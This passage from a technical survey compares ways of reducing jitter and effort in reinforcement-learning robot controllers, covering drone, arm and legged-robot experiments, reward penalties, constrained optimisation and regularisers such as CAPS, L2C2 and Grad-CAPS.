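Ségas and colleagues show how much heat can limit a learned gait. Carrying a 5 kg load at 1 m/s, their robot drew 244 watts under the baseline policy and walked for 19 minutes before an overheated motor shut it down. Under a policy trained to keep the motors cool, it drew 142 watts and walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty. The main visible difference was that the robot crouched under the baseline policy and stood upright under the other. The comparison measures the effects of high torque, so it would be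 wrong to cite it as a measure of the effects of jitter.

*Neuroflight* (Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros, 2019) describes how rapid switching can make drone motors fail. The electronic speed controller drives excessive current through the windings to change the motor's speed at every reversal. The windings overheat, their insulation fails, and the exposed wires short-circuit and burn out the motor.

Gear teeth have a small gap between them, called backlash. When the torque reverses, the teeth cross this gap and strike the opposite side. A policy that reverses its command many times a second plausibly wears out a gearbox sooner, but the evidence is much weaker than the frequency of the claim suggests. Mysore and colleagues write that their smoothing method significantly reduced motor wear, but their flight results cover only tracking error, current and smoothness. Ahn and colleagues also state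 that oscillation accelerates wear, and one of the two papers they cite is the one by Mysore and colleagues. Neither group measured wear. Researchers could test the claim directly by running a smooth policy and a jittery one for the same number of hours and measuring backlash or bearing noise before and after.

A robot's body normally filters out fast changes in force, but not near a resonance, a frequency at which a part naturally vibrates. With a damping ratio of 0.02, which is low but realistic for a metal structure, a force oscillating at the resonance moves the part 25 times as far as a constant force of the same size would. A simulator that treats every link as perfectly rigid has no such resonances.

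*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) compares two walking policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. One was trained with smoothness penalties in its reward, and the other with limits on how much its motion could change. In the upper body, the policy trained with limits had a lower action rate (0.10 instead of 0.25), lower joint acceleration (1.75 instead of 3.82) and 29% lower mechanical energy. Motion sensors on the head, torso and wrist also recorded less shaking. The policy trained with penalties was already smoothed, so the differences from an unsmoothed policy would probably be larger. The legs improved less because the designers set looser limits there.

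### The Neuroflight drone

The most detailed measurements come from a racing drone with four rotors. Its pilot commands rotation rates about three axes, and a controller turns them into four motor signals. On most drones this is a PID controller, which computes its output from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Neuroflight, which Koch and colleagues released in 2019, replaced the PID controller with a small neural network trained in simulation with PPO.

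In an earlier version of the simulator, the reward measured only the error in rotation rate. The resulting controllers constantly overcorrected, like a PID controller with its gains set too high. Koch and colleagues added rewards for low and steady motor output, which reduced the change between consecutive outputs by 88% in simulation. The drone could then fly rolls, flips and dives, even in gusts above 30 miles per hour. In flight, its average tracking error was 15 degrees per second, compared with 2.8 for the same commands in simulation. Part of the difference came from the wind, and part from the simulated drone, which was based on a model three times as heavy as the real one.

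In early measurements with the motors armed and idling, the drone drew only slightly more current under Neuroflight (0.67 amperes) than under PID (0.60 amperes). Koch and colleagues did not measure the current in flight.

A much larger problem appeared in later flights with an improved Neuroflight controller, when the motors overheated and Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues had to cut their tests short. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) reports that, of dozens of controllers trained in simulation, this was the only one that was controllable on the real drone. Its motor signals had a spectral peak at about 330 Hz. The newer controllers in the same study ran at 730 Hz, a rate at which no oscillation can exceed 365 Hz. If the Neuroflight controller also ran at that rate, its command reversed at almost every step.

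In their other 2020 study, Mysore and colleagues tested Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), which adds two penalties to the training loss. The temporal penalty discourages different actions in consecutive states, and the spatial penalty discourages different actions for slightly altered readings. The table compares the flight results with the smoothness scores from simulation. The scores are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is smoother.

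| Controller | Tracking error in flight (degrees/s) | Current in flight (A) | Smoothness in flight | Smoothness in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 | 3.23 |
| PPO, temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 | 0.056 |
| PPO, spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 | 0.021 |
| PPO with CAPS (both) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 | 0.021 |

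CAPS cut the current by 79% compared with Neuroflight. A 1.5 ampere-hour battery, the size that Koch and colleagues listed for this drone, would in theory last 3.9 minutes at Neuroflight's current and 18.5 minutes at CAPS's. But the tracking error rose from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second, which Mysore and colleagues considered acceptable for real flight.

Neuroflight tracked the pilot's commands almost as well as PID but drew nearly three times the current. The drone's inertia evidently absorbed most of the shaking, so the tracking error did not reflect what was happening in the motors.

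Most of Neuroflight's jitter was visible in simulation, before the first flight. Its smoothness score there was already 11 times that of PID, and moving to the real drone raised both scores by about a third. These figures, from a table by Mysore and colleagues, only partly support their explanation that differences between simulator and reality caused the oscillation. The simulation gave no current readings, so it could not show how the jitter affected current draw.

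The versions with one penalty fit the noise inequality fairly well. The temporal penalty acts along the drone's own motion and does little to limit sensitivity in other directions. The version with only this penalty was the least smooth of the three in flight, and its score was about 20 times as high as in simulation. The spatial penalty alone gave smoother flight, but the controller responded so weakly that its tracking error was the largest in the table.

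The electrical current measurements need some caution. A drone of a given weight needs a certain thrust to stay in the air, so CAPS using 40% less current than a well-tuned PID controller is surprising. Differences in how the pilot flew may explain part of this, and the current varied by ±2.32 amperes across the ten CAPS controllers. The gap between CAPS and Neuroflight is too large for such differences to account for it entirely, but that comparison is between a single Neuroflight controller, chosen because it could fly, and the average of ten CAPS controllers that could all fly.

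In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore and colleagues also saved energy, but without CAPS. They kept ordinary PPO and changed the reward, the policy's inputs and the training commands. Their controllers drew 5.86 amperes on average, with a tracking error of only 4.20 degrees per second. The spectral peak moved from 330 to about 130 Hz and became much smaller. The two quite different remedies brought the current down to a similar level, which suggests that the saving came from removing the oscillation and did not depend on the method.

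The same study measured the simulator's accuracy by replaying motor signals recorded during 160 half-second segments of real flight. After 3 milliseconds, about two control steps, the simulated and real rotation rates differed by 3.05 degrees per second on average, and the difference kept growing. The researchers argue that a controller needs the simulator to be accurate only over those two steps. That argument is reasonable for a single correction but less so for oscillation, which can build up over many steps from a small timing error. Their preliminary tests also suggested that longer training in simulation made the real motor signals noisier.

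### The Franka arm

On the drone, oscillation wasted energy but hardly affected tracking. It matters more on a robot arm that has to hold still at a target. In October 2026 Ahn and colleagues published tests on a Franka Research 3 arm, with policies that used camera images, target coordinates and joint readings. In the Reach task, the arm had to move its hand to a point and stay within 5 or 10 cm of it for one second. In Place Cube, it had to put down a cube within 5 cm of a target on the table.

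The paper that introduced CATS, a method that penalises only differences between consecutive actions, compared it with plain PPO and CAPS. The policy with the best simulated success rate from each method then ran on a real robot arm without further training.

| Task | Setting | PPO | CAPS | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, within 5 cm | Simulation | 88.5% | 99.9% | 100% |
| | Real, 36 trials | 2.8% | 0% | 16.7% |
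| Reach, within 10 cm | Simulation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Real, 36 trials | 8.3% | 50.0% | 72.2% |
| Place Cube | Simulation | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| | Real, 10 trials | 40% | 60% | 50% |

Plain PPO succeeded in one of 36 real trials at the 5 cm threshold. The arm swung back and forth around the target more widely than in simulation and could not stay close to it. PPO's smoothness score (lower is smoother) rose from 4.3 in simulation to 6.1 on the real arm, while the scores of CAPS and CATS stayed near 0.1.

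Removing the oscillation raised the number of successes under the 10 cm criterion from 3 of 36 with PPO to 18 with CAPS and 26 with CATS. The arm was still imprecise, since CAPS, which had the smoothest commands, never met the 5 cm criterion and CATS met it only six times. Something other than jitter must account for the remaining error, perhaps the difference between simulated and real camera images.

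An ordinary PPO policy would probably do better than this test suggests, because Ahn and colleagues left out the reward penalties that practitioners often add. But they also scaled down the position commands and used a compliant low-level controller for all three methods so that PPO could run safely, and the plain policy might have done worse without that protection.

The 36 trials also tested only one trained policy per method. They show convincingly that this PPO policy failed where the two smoothed policies often succeeded, but they cannot establish that CATS transfers better than CAPS, because another training run might reverse their ranking.

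For Place Cube, the success rates correspond to four, six and five successes in ten trials, and ten trials are too few to rank the methods. PPO came closer to the others here, although its commands were still about ten times less smooth. Ahn and colleagues point out that the arm only had to approach the target and let go of the cube, so it did not need to hold still afterwards.

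## Charging for effort and for changes of action in the reward

The most direct remedy for a reward that ignores effort is to subtract a penalty at every step for effort or for abrupt changes in the command. Ahn and colleagues describe penalties on action changes as widely used. Effort and action-change penalties reduce extreme and jittery commands, but the result depends heavily on their weight, and a badly chosen weight can stop the agent from learning the task.

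### The common terms

With aₜ for the command at step t, ρ for the weight and n for the number of action components, five terms cover most of what designers add:

- squared action: −ρ‖aₜ‖²
- absolute action: −ρ Σ|aₜ,ⱼ|
- squared change: −ρ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖²
- squared second difference: −ρ‖aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂‖²
- bounded bonus: +(ρ/n) Σ exp(−|aₜ,ⱼ − aₜ₋₁,ⱼ|/κ)

The squared and absolute action terms are action penalties, which grow with the size of the command. The squared change is the usual change penalty. The second-difference term is zero for a steady ramp and penalizes only changes in the command's slope. The bonus comes from *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026), which trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm for work on the Moon. The bonus equals ρ when no command changes and shrinks as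 the changes grow, with κ setting how quickly it falls.

The table gives the average charge or bonus per step for one actuator, with ρ = 1 and κ = 0.25.

| Command | Squared action | Squared change | Squared second difference | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rising from −1 to 1 by 0.1 per step | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Alternating between −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
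| Alternating between −1 and 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 0.0003 |

A squared-action penalty is as large for holding full force as for switching between the force limits at every step, so it reduces switching only by making the commands smaller. It also penalizes the steady torque an arm needs to hold up a load, whereas a penalty on changes in action does not.

The squared change penalizes one large jump more than a series of small steps, while the bonus does the reverse. If the agent moves a command from −1 to 1, the squared-change penalty totals 4 for a single jump and 0.4 for ten equal steps. Under the bonus, the agent loses one step's bonus for the single jump and 5.5 steps' worth for the ten steps of 0.2. The bonus therefore discourages constant trembling but penalizes an occasional full switch only lightly.

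### Why the agent needs to know its previous action

A change penalty depends on something that the robot's sensors may not show. Suppose the robot reaches the same position and speed twice, once after a command of 0.5 and once after −0.5. Repeating the previous command is free both times, but an agent that does not know what that command was cannot repeat it. If the two histories are equally common, its critic can learn only the average charge for an action a:

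½(a − 0.5)² + ½(a + 0.5)² = a² + 0.25

This is a squared-action penalty plus a constant. The designer has asked for steady commands, and the agent has learned to prefer small ones.

When the reward penalizes changes of action, designers usually add the previous action to the observation, as Seyde and colleagues did in their experiments. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues' policy receives 261 numbers, including the previous command to each of its 18 joints. A second-difference penalty requires the last two actions in the observation.

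Exploration noise also adds to the penalty on changes of action. If the policy's mean stays constant but each action contains independent noise with standard deviation 0.5, the squared difference between consecutive actions averages 0.5. The agent can reduce this penalty by exploring less.

### How an action penalty lowers the gain

The one-dimensional tracking task shows exactly what an action penalty does to the best policy. An action a changes the gap from s to s − a, and each step now costs

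s² + ρa²

without discounting. Because the cost is quadratic, the lowest total cost from a gap s has the form Ps² for some number P. It must equal the cost of the present step plus the lowest cost from the next gap:

Ps² = min over a of [s² + ρa² + P(s − a)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = Ps/(ρ + P). Substituting this back gives P² = ρ + P, so the best rule is a = s/P. The gain, the fraction of the gap that the policy closes in one step, is 1/P.

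The table compares three weights. Effort is the sum of a² from a starting gap of 1. The last column gives the spread of the command around a fixed goal, as a multiple of the sensor noise's standard deviation, assuming the noise is independent from one reading to the next.

| Weight ρ | P | Gain | Steps until gap is below 1% | Effort | Command spread from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
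| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 3 | 1/3 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

A weight of 2 cuts the effort by two thirds and the noise in the command by 59%, but the point takes seven steps to settle instead of one. The point also follows a moving goal less closely. If the goal moves by 0.1 per step, the gap between them settles at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the three gains.

A lower gain helps when commands take effect one step late. The point then settles only if the gain is below 1, and the policy with the heaviest penalty settles fastest. Its oscillation shrinks by 42% per step, compared with 29% for a gain of 1/2.

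The penalty may also make the policy easier to learn, because errors in the critic shift the best action less. The curvature of the exact Q-function in the action is 2P², or 2, 8 and 18 for the three weights. An error with the same slope therefore moves the best action a quarter as far at ρ = 2 as at ρ = 0. If the critic's errors grow in proportion to the total cost, the action moves half as far instead of a quarter.

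### Units and control rate

A penalty weight can be interpreted only if the units of the action are known. For a motor with a torque limit of 20 newton-metres, a weight of 0.001 on squared torque in newton-metres gives the same penalty as a weight of 0.4 when torque is expressed as a fraction of the limit before squaring.

Many robot policies output target joint angles, and squaring those outputs doesn't measure effort. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues multiply the policy's output by 0.25 for the legs and 0.5 for the arm, then add the result to a default pose. Squaring that output would penalize the robot for holding any other pose, regardless of torque. The same change in output also shifts an arm joint's target angle twice as far as a leg joint's, but the smoothness penalty is the same for both.

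The control rate also matters. In the tracking example, a policy with ρ = 2 takes seven steps to settle, which is 140 milliseconds at 50 Hz and 70 milliseconds at 100 Hz. Penalties on changes of action depend on the rate even more. A command that rises smoothly from −1 to 1 over a second makes 50 changes of 0.04 at 50 Hz, and their squares sum to 0.08. At 500 Hz it makes 500 changes of 0.004, and their squares sum to 0.008. If the agent also receives its task reward at every step, the total task reward is ten times as large at 500 Hz, so the penalty for the same motion is 100 times smaller relative to that reward.

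Dividing each change in action by the length of the control step before squaring it removes this dependence for smooth motions. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues multiply their whole reward by the length of the control step, which makes their weights rates per second. This corrects for the number of steps but not for the size of the change between them.

### Penalties on dense rewards

Seyde and colleagues tested action penalties on a pendulum that a motor has to swing upright. Without a penalty, two-valued and Gaussian policies both came close to the optimal mapping from states to actions, and the two-valued policy learned faster. With a penalty on the squared action, the Gaussian policy received more reward, because the two-valued policy kept applying full force after the pendulum was upright and was penalized for it.

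With a penalty on the absolute value of the action, the optimal policy applies either full force in one direction or the other, or no force. A policy restricted to these three actions can represent that optimum, but it learned much more slowly than the Gaussian policy. Seyde and colleagues attribute this to how often it chose zero force during exploration.

Further experiments tested a penalty on squared actions, a penalty on changes of action, and both together in a simulated walker and quadruped. On the quadruped, the policy's mean commands became smaller and changed more gradually, as intended, but the agents could receive less of the original reward. Robustness to sensor faults and delays improved only slightly.

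The drop in the original reward is partly a result of the designer's choice to add the penalties, since that reward gives no credit for gentler commands. The drop is a reason to reject the penalties only if the lost performance matters more than the saved effort. The weak gain in robustness is more disappointing, because robustness is a common reason for wanting smooth control.

### When the agent learns to do nothing

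Sparse rewards make penalties riskier, because the agent pays for moving before it has found out what movement can earn. Seyde and colleagues tested this on Cartpole Swingup, Walker Walk and Quadruped Run. For the walker and quadruped, they made the reward sparse by setting every step's reward below 0.5 to zero and stretching the rest to the range from 0 to 1. The penalised version then subtracted

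0.5 · ‖a‖²/n

at each step. Full force on every joint therefore costs 0.5 per step, or 500 points over an episode of 1,000 steps.

On the sparse-reward tasks with an action penalty, the Gaussian agents converged to a return of zero because they learned to avoid the penalty by barely acting. Agents that could choose between full force and zero failed in the same way, but agents limited to the two extreme actions solved the tasks.

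For a Gaussian policy centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, exploration incurs an average penalty of about 0.125 per step. Until the policy finds the reward, every reduction in movement raises its return. A two-valued policy always has a² = 1 for each joint, so its penalty is 0.5 at every step. Because this penalty is the same for every behaviour, it cannot push the policy towards inactivity, but it cannot make the policy gentler either.

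Even with the penalty, a policy that used full force and earned the full reward of 1 per step would net 0.5 per step. The Gaussian agents stopped exploring before they found such a policy.

### Whether change penalties can increase oscillation

Ahn and colleagues write that earlier work found that reward penalties increased oscillation when rewards were sparse, and they cite three papers. The earliest, *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021), tested agents in a driving simulator with discrete actions such as changing lane, accelerating and braking. It measured the share of steps on which the agent's action differed from its previous one.

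Chen and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from the reward for every change of action during training, and evaluated the agents without the penalty. In Two-Way, a task with other vehicles to overtake, the penalty reduced switching for DQN, SAC and their own method. In Intersection, where the reward is sparse, it increased switching. They conjecture that the penalty conflicts with the structure of the sparse reward and leads the agents into a poor local optimum.

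That conjecture is incomplete, because the obvious local optimum is to repeat one action forever, which would bring the switching rate to zero. There are at least two plausible explanations for the increase in switching. The penalty may have kept the agents from learning the task, leaving their choices closer to random. An agent that picks at random among five actions changes its action on 80% of steps. Alternatively, the agents may have lacked the information needed to avoid the penalty. Chen and colleagues describe the state as mainly the positions and motion of vehicles, and if it did not include the previous action, DQN and SAC could not determine which action would avoid the penalty. This explanation fits Chen and colleagues' own method less well, because that method does receive the previous action.

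The experiment is weak evidence for a general warning because it used one penalty weight and discrete actions, and the increase appeared in only one of the two tasks. Together with the results of Seyde and colleagues, it does suggest that a penalty is risky when the agent has not yet found the reward, but the agent may become inactive instead of restless.

### Raising the charge during training

If a penalty is most likely to do harm early in training, the designer can start with a weak one and strengthen it later. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues do this for safety limits such as maximum joint torque and walking speed. When the robot exceeds a limit, their method cuts off future reward with a probability that grows with the violation. They raise the maximum probability from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training, so that the policy does not become too cautious before it can do the task. They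 keep the weights on effort and smoothness fixed. Ahn and colleagues likewise start with a weak smoothness term in the training loss and strengthen it later.

With a schedule, the designer must still choose the final weight, and may find it hard to say how much reward to subtract for each newton-metre of torque. The required walking speed is easier to state.

### Minimising effort subject to a required performance

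Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, therefore let the designer set a minimum performance and made the agent minimise effort subject to it:

minimise the expected effort, subject to expected reward ≥ r̄ per step

Their agent learns one critic output for the reward, Q_r, and another for the effort, Q_c. It then chooses actions that maximise

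λ(Q_r − V̄) − Q_c, with V̄ = r̄/(1 − γ)

The multiplier λ rises while the reward is below the requirement and falls while it is above. The weight on effort relative to reward is 1/λ, so it is adjusted during training and the designer doesn't have to guess it.

Bohez and colleagues divide the expression by λ + 1 to stop large values of λ from destabilising training. They start λ at its maximum, so the agent at first optimises almost entirely for the task. Effort begins to count only after the agent performs well enough, so the penalty rises without a fixed schedule.

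They tested the method with MPO on three Control Suite tasks, requiring an average reward of 0.9 out of 1. The table compares it with using no effort term and with using the fixed term from the original benchmark. Each cell gives the average task reward and the average size of the control signal.

| Task | Required reward | No effort term | Original fixed term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0.891 / 0.30 | 0.885 / 1.92 | 0.895 / 0.73 |
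| Humanoid, standing | 0.961 / 5.6 | 0.964 / 37.2 | 0.952 / 27.5 |
| Humanoid, walking | 0.869 / 21.6 | 0.953 / 26.8 | 0.957 / 29.6 |

On the cart-pole and the standing humanoid, the control signal was about 85% smaller than with no effort term, with almost no loss of reward, so most of the effort was evidently unnecessary. On the walking humanoid, the agent saved effort by slowing down until its reward was near the required level. With the original fixed term, the walking humanoid's control signal was larger than with no term at all.

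#### How sensitive a fixed weight can be

The same study shows why fixed weights are hard to tune. Bohez and colleagues trained agents in a realistic simulation of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, with a reward for forward speed and a penalty for motor power. They tried four fixed weights, both with no cap on the speed reward and with no extra reward above a target speed. The table shows the results for uncapped speed and for a target of 0.5 m/s, averaged over four training runs.

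| Weight on power | Unlimited: speed, power | Target 0.5 m/s: speed, power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.00 m/s, 55 W | 0.00 m/s, 61 W |
| 0.001 | 1.25 m/s, 775 W | 0.63 m/s, 251 W |
| 0.0003 | 1.24 m/s, 1,557 W | 0.63 m/s, 333 W |
| 0.0001 | 1.24 m/s, 1,656 W | 0.76 m/s, 808 W |
| Learned by the constrained method | – | 0.55 m/s, 143 W |

With unlimited speed, a threefold change in the weight made the difference between a robot that stood still and one that ran to the end of its course before time was up. No tested weight produced a moderate walk. Capping the reward at the target helped, but the constrained agent came closer to the target and used 43% less power than the agent trained with the best fixed weight.

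The constrained agent's advantage was smaller at low speeds. At a target of 0.1 m/s, the agent trained with a fixed weight of 0.001 was just as accurate and used 104 watts, compared with 127 for the constrained agent.

A single average requirement can also produce uneven motion, because a robot may meet it by alternating between too fast and too slow. Bohez and colleagues let λ depend on the state, which held the speed closer to the target during training than one shared multiplier did. The requirement must still be chosen carefully, because one set too high would leave no room to save effort, and one set too low can lead the agent to slow down, as the walking humanoid did.

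The requirement can also go on the smoothness instead of the task, as in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*.

### Terms and weights in recent work

*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) tested penalties on changes of action, with weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, on agents that imitate recorded motions. The largest weight slowed learning but eventually gave better imitation, measured by the imitation reward alone, except on the backflip, which the agents failed to learn at that weight. A backflip plausibly needs a sudden burst of force at take-off, which a penalty on rapid changes would discourage.

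The better imitation on the other motions suggests that smoothness doesn't always reduce performance, which is consistent with the higher returns of some agents with smoothed critics.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues' reward for the lunar robot has these weights per second, with each term or group lying between zero and its weight:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reaching the commanded hand pose | 5.0 |
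| Stability | 0.4 |
| Low mechanical power, legs | 0.5 |
| Low mechanical power, arm | 0.2 |
| Small command changes, legs | 0.2 |
| Small command changes, arm | 0.25 |

Smoothness accounts for 7% of the maximum reward. Because the smoothness bonus is averaged over the joints in each group, constant trembling in one of the 12 leg joints lowers the reward by at most 0.017, about a third of one per cent of the pose reward. The trembling would raise the total reward if it improved the pose reward by more than that.

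The power term also fails to penalize a motor for holding a heavy load still. The term is torque times joint speed, so it is zero when the joint doesn't move, even though the current still heats the windings. A penalty on squared torque would account for that heat.

#### Why the lunar robot earns a bonus

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues chose bonuses over penalties because of how their safety limits work. Exceeding a limit multiplies the reward by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the violation. If the task contributes 0.2 and a penalty subtracts 0.5, the reward is −0.3. Breaking a limit with δ = 0.25 raises it to −0.225, and a violation with δ = 1 raises it to zero, so the agent gains by behaving unsafely. Motions that break limits often involve high power and abrupt commands, so the multiplier weakens the penalty on the motions it should discourage. When every term is positive, a violation can only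 reduce the reward.

The argument is convincing when the total reward is negative but weaker when the task reward outweighs the penalties, because a violation still shrinks a positive total that includes a penalty. The factor 1 − δ weakens the incentive from a bonus exactly as much as the incentive from a penalty, so the main benefit of the bonus is that it keeps the total above zero. Keeping the total above zero also matters in any task where a fall ends the episode, because an agent that expects only negative rewards does better by falling early.

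### The dispute over reward terms

The best argument for penalizing effort and changes of action is that the designer wants to limit energy use and wear, and a reward that omits them defines a different problem. Because the penalties are part of the return, the critic's value estimates include future ones, so an agent can learn to issue a large command now if that avoids several later. The penalties need only a line or two of code and work with any algorithm.

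Mysore and colleagues object that reward terms affect the policy only indirectly. The designer knows exactly how the penalty ρa² changes with the action, but an ordinary agent has to estimate the effect from samples, usually through a learned value function that may be wrong. They call this way of shaping behaviour tedious and unintuitive, and note that it does not guarantee the desired result. Chen and colleagues add that the penalties change the original objective and need new weights for each task.

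The complaint about tuning penalty weights is well founded. On Minitaur, changing the weight by a factor of three determined whether the robot moved at all, and the weights in the motion-imitation tests spanned a factor of 100. But the alternatives have weights too, and the critic-smoothing method of Lee and colleagues needed different weights for different tasks.

The indirectness of reward terms is a real handicap, but it does not mean that they fail. Mysore and colleagues themselves used a redesigned reward as part of their remedy in *How to Train your Quadrotor*.

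The penalties change the objective, which is a fault only if the original objective already included everything that matters to the designer. When the unwanted switching comes from errors in learning, however, the designer may have nothing to add to the reward and may only want the network to respond less sharply. A term in the training loss can penalize sharp responses directly.

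## Smoothing the policy through its training loss and its network

A smoothness regulariser adds a term to the loss used to train the policy network. This term measures how much the network's output changes between two inputs. The reward stays the same, so the critic's value estimates don't penalise abrupt commands. Instead, the extra term trains the actor to avoid them. The training program can calculate the term's derivative exactly because the term depends only on the network and recorded observations.

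If the smoothness term is in the policy's loss instead of the reward, the agent does not need to observe its previous action. The term can also use the policy's mean action, so exploration noise does not add to it. However, unlike a reward penalty, a loss term does not account for how actions affect later states. It compares the policy's outputs at two recorded states, even though a different first action would have led to a different second state.

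### The CAPS objective

Most later methods start from CAPS, which Mysore and colleagues introduced in 2020. It maximises

J − λ_T · ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖ − λ_S · ‖π(s) − π(s̄)‖

J is the algorithm's usual objective, π is the policy, s and s′ are consecutive states from the agent's experience, and s̄ is s with Gaussian noise added. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of the temporal and spatial penalties.

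One update on the tracking task shows how the terms combine. Suppose the policy is a = ks with k = 1.8, so it overshoots, and the critic's estimate is −(s − a)². At a gap of 0.3, the policy moves the point by 0.54. This leaves a gap of −0.24, where the next action is −0.432. The update weighs three effects of k:

- Each unit of k adds 0.54 to the difference between these two actions.
- If the noise turns the gap of 0.3 into 0.4, each unit of k adds 0.1 to the spatial difference.
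- Each unit of k lowers the critic's estimate by 0.144.

Lee and colleagues used CAPS weights of λ_T = 0.1 and λ_S = 0.5 on most of their tasks. With these weights, the total slope is 0.144 + 0.054 + 0.05 = 0.248. At a learning rate of 0.1, k falls to 1.775, compared with 1.786 without smoothing. A real update applies the same calculation to a batch of states and thousands of network weights.

Once k is below 1, the objectives conflict, because a steeper policy would raise the critic's estimate but make the output less smooth. Many later versions square the distance. With a squared temporal term and no spatial term, k settles where 1 − k = λ_T·k³, which gives k = 0.92 for λ_T = 0.1, 0.68 for λ_T = 1 and 0.39 for λ_T = 10. The point then approaches its goal gradually instead of in one step.

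### What CAPS did on the 2020 benchmarks

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS with four algorithms on four simulated tasks, with 11 training runs for each combination. The smoothness score improved in all 16 combinations. On Pendulum, the return fell with three of the four algorithms. The scores in the table are multiplied by 1,000, and a lower score means smoother control.

| Algorithm on Pendulum | Return | Smoothness score |
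|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −146 → −188 | 47.6 → 7.1 |
| SAC | −140 → −166 | 9.3 → 4.9 |
| TD3 | −153 → −173 | 43.9 → 5.9 |
| PPO | −669 → −590 | 9.3 → 8.1 |

The researchers attribute the lower returns to the smoother agents reaching the goal more slowly, which matches the tracking example. PPO is an exception only because it had barely learned the task. On Ant, the average return rose with all four algorithms, but in most cases by less than the spread between runs.

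CAPS also simplified the reward for the simulated drone. With tracking error as the only reward, the regularised policy followed commands about as well as plain PPO while its motor signals stayed below 20% of the maximum. Training took a million steps, a tenth as many as Neuroflight needed. Real flight still required an added reward for minimum thrust, because a smoothness term does not account for gravity.

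### L2C2: a neighbourhood that follows the motion

The noise in the spatial term needs a size, and one size rarely suits an observation that mixes metres, radians and speeds. Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, took the size from the robot's own motion. For each recorded step from s to s′, training compares the policy at s with its output at

s̃ = s + u · (s′ − s)

where u is a random number between about −1 and 1, drawn separately for each reading. If a joint moved by 0.01 radians during the step, the comparison covers angles within 0.01 radians. The weight is highest close to s and falls to a hundredth of that at the edge of the neighbourhood. A similar term smooths the value function, but removing it made little difference in Kobayashi's tests.

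L2C2 measures change as the squared Hellinger distance between the two action distributions. For Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means d apart, this equals 1 − exp(−d²/8σ²). With σ = 0.1, a difference of 0.1 gives 0.12, a difference of 0.5 gives 0.96 and a difference of 1 gives almost exactly 1. Halving a jump of 1 therefore lowers the term by only 4%, so L2C2 discourages small tremors but gives the policy very little incentive to shrink large switches, whether or not the task needs them. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* points out that training estimates the distance from a single sampled action, which adds noise to the signal.

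Kobayashi compared the methods on four tasks with noisy observations, using 18 training runs each. The table gives the return and the average change between consecutive actions.

| Task | No smoothing | CAPS | L2C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 650 / 0.084 | 240 / 0.026 | 694 / 0.075 |
| Reacher | 14.7 / 0.132 | −1.6 / 0.003 | 15.4 / 0.096 |
| Hopper | 1,562 / 0.157 | 762 / 0.004 | 2,092 / 0.174 |
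| Ant | 2,724 / 0.635 | 911 / 0.002 | 2,763 / 0.531 |

With CAPS, the actions hardly changed on three of the tasks, so the robot could not do what the task required. This result is a reason to be careful with untuned weights, but it is weak evidence against CAPS itself, because Kobayashi took the weights from the published code, whereas Mysore and colleagues had chosen weights for each task and algorithm.

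The moving neighbourhood shrinks to almost nothing when a robot stands still, because consecutive readings then hardly differ. This is a weakness because the sensor noise on a real robot stays as large as before. Kobayashi trained on noisy readings, which prevent the neighbourhood from shrinking this far, but training on clean readings does not.

### Grad-CAPS: charging for zigzags

A penalty on the change in action charges a steady ramp as much as a zigzag with steps of the same size. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore penalised the difference between one change and the next. They also divided it by the net change over both steps, so that the charge would not depend on the units of the action. Their examples show the intended effect:

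| Two consecutive changes | Difference between them | Divided by net change |
|---|---|---|
| +15, −10 | 25 | 5 |
| +3, −2 | 5 | 5 |
| +15, +10 | 5 | 0.2 |
| +3, +2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The penalty for a zigzag is 25 times that for the corresponding steady movement, at either scale. But dividing by the net change makes the penalty very large when that change is near zero, so the final formula multiplies the difference by tanh(1/|net change|) instead. This undoes much of the normalisation for ordinary policies. If commands lie between −1 and 1, the net change is at most 2 in magnitude and the factor stays between 0.46 and 1. Changes of +0.3 and −0.2 give a penalty of 0.5, and changes of +0.03 and −0.02 give 0.05, so the penalty still depends on scale. The penalty for the larger zigzag is also only about five times that for the steady movement of +0.3 and +0.2.

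Kwak and Hwang give a different formula for Grad-CAPS. It divides by the tanh of the net change and squares the result, which keeps the penalty nearly independent of scale for small changes. Papers that test "Grad-CAPS" may therefore be testing different losses.

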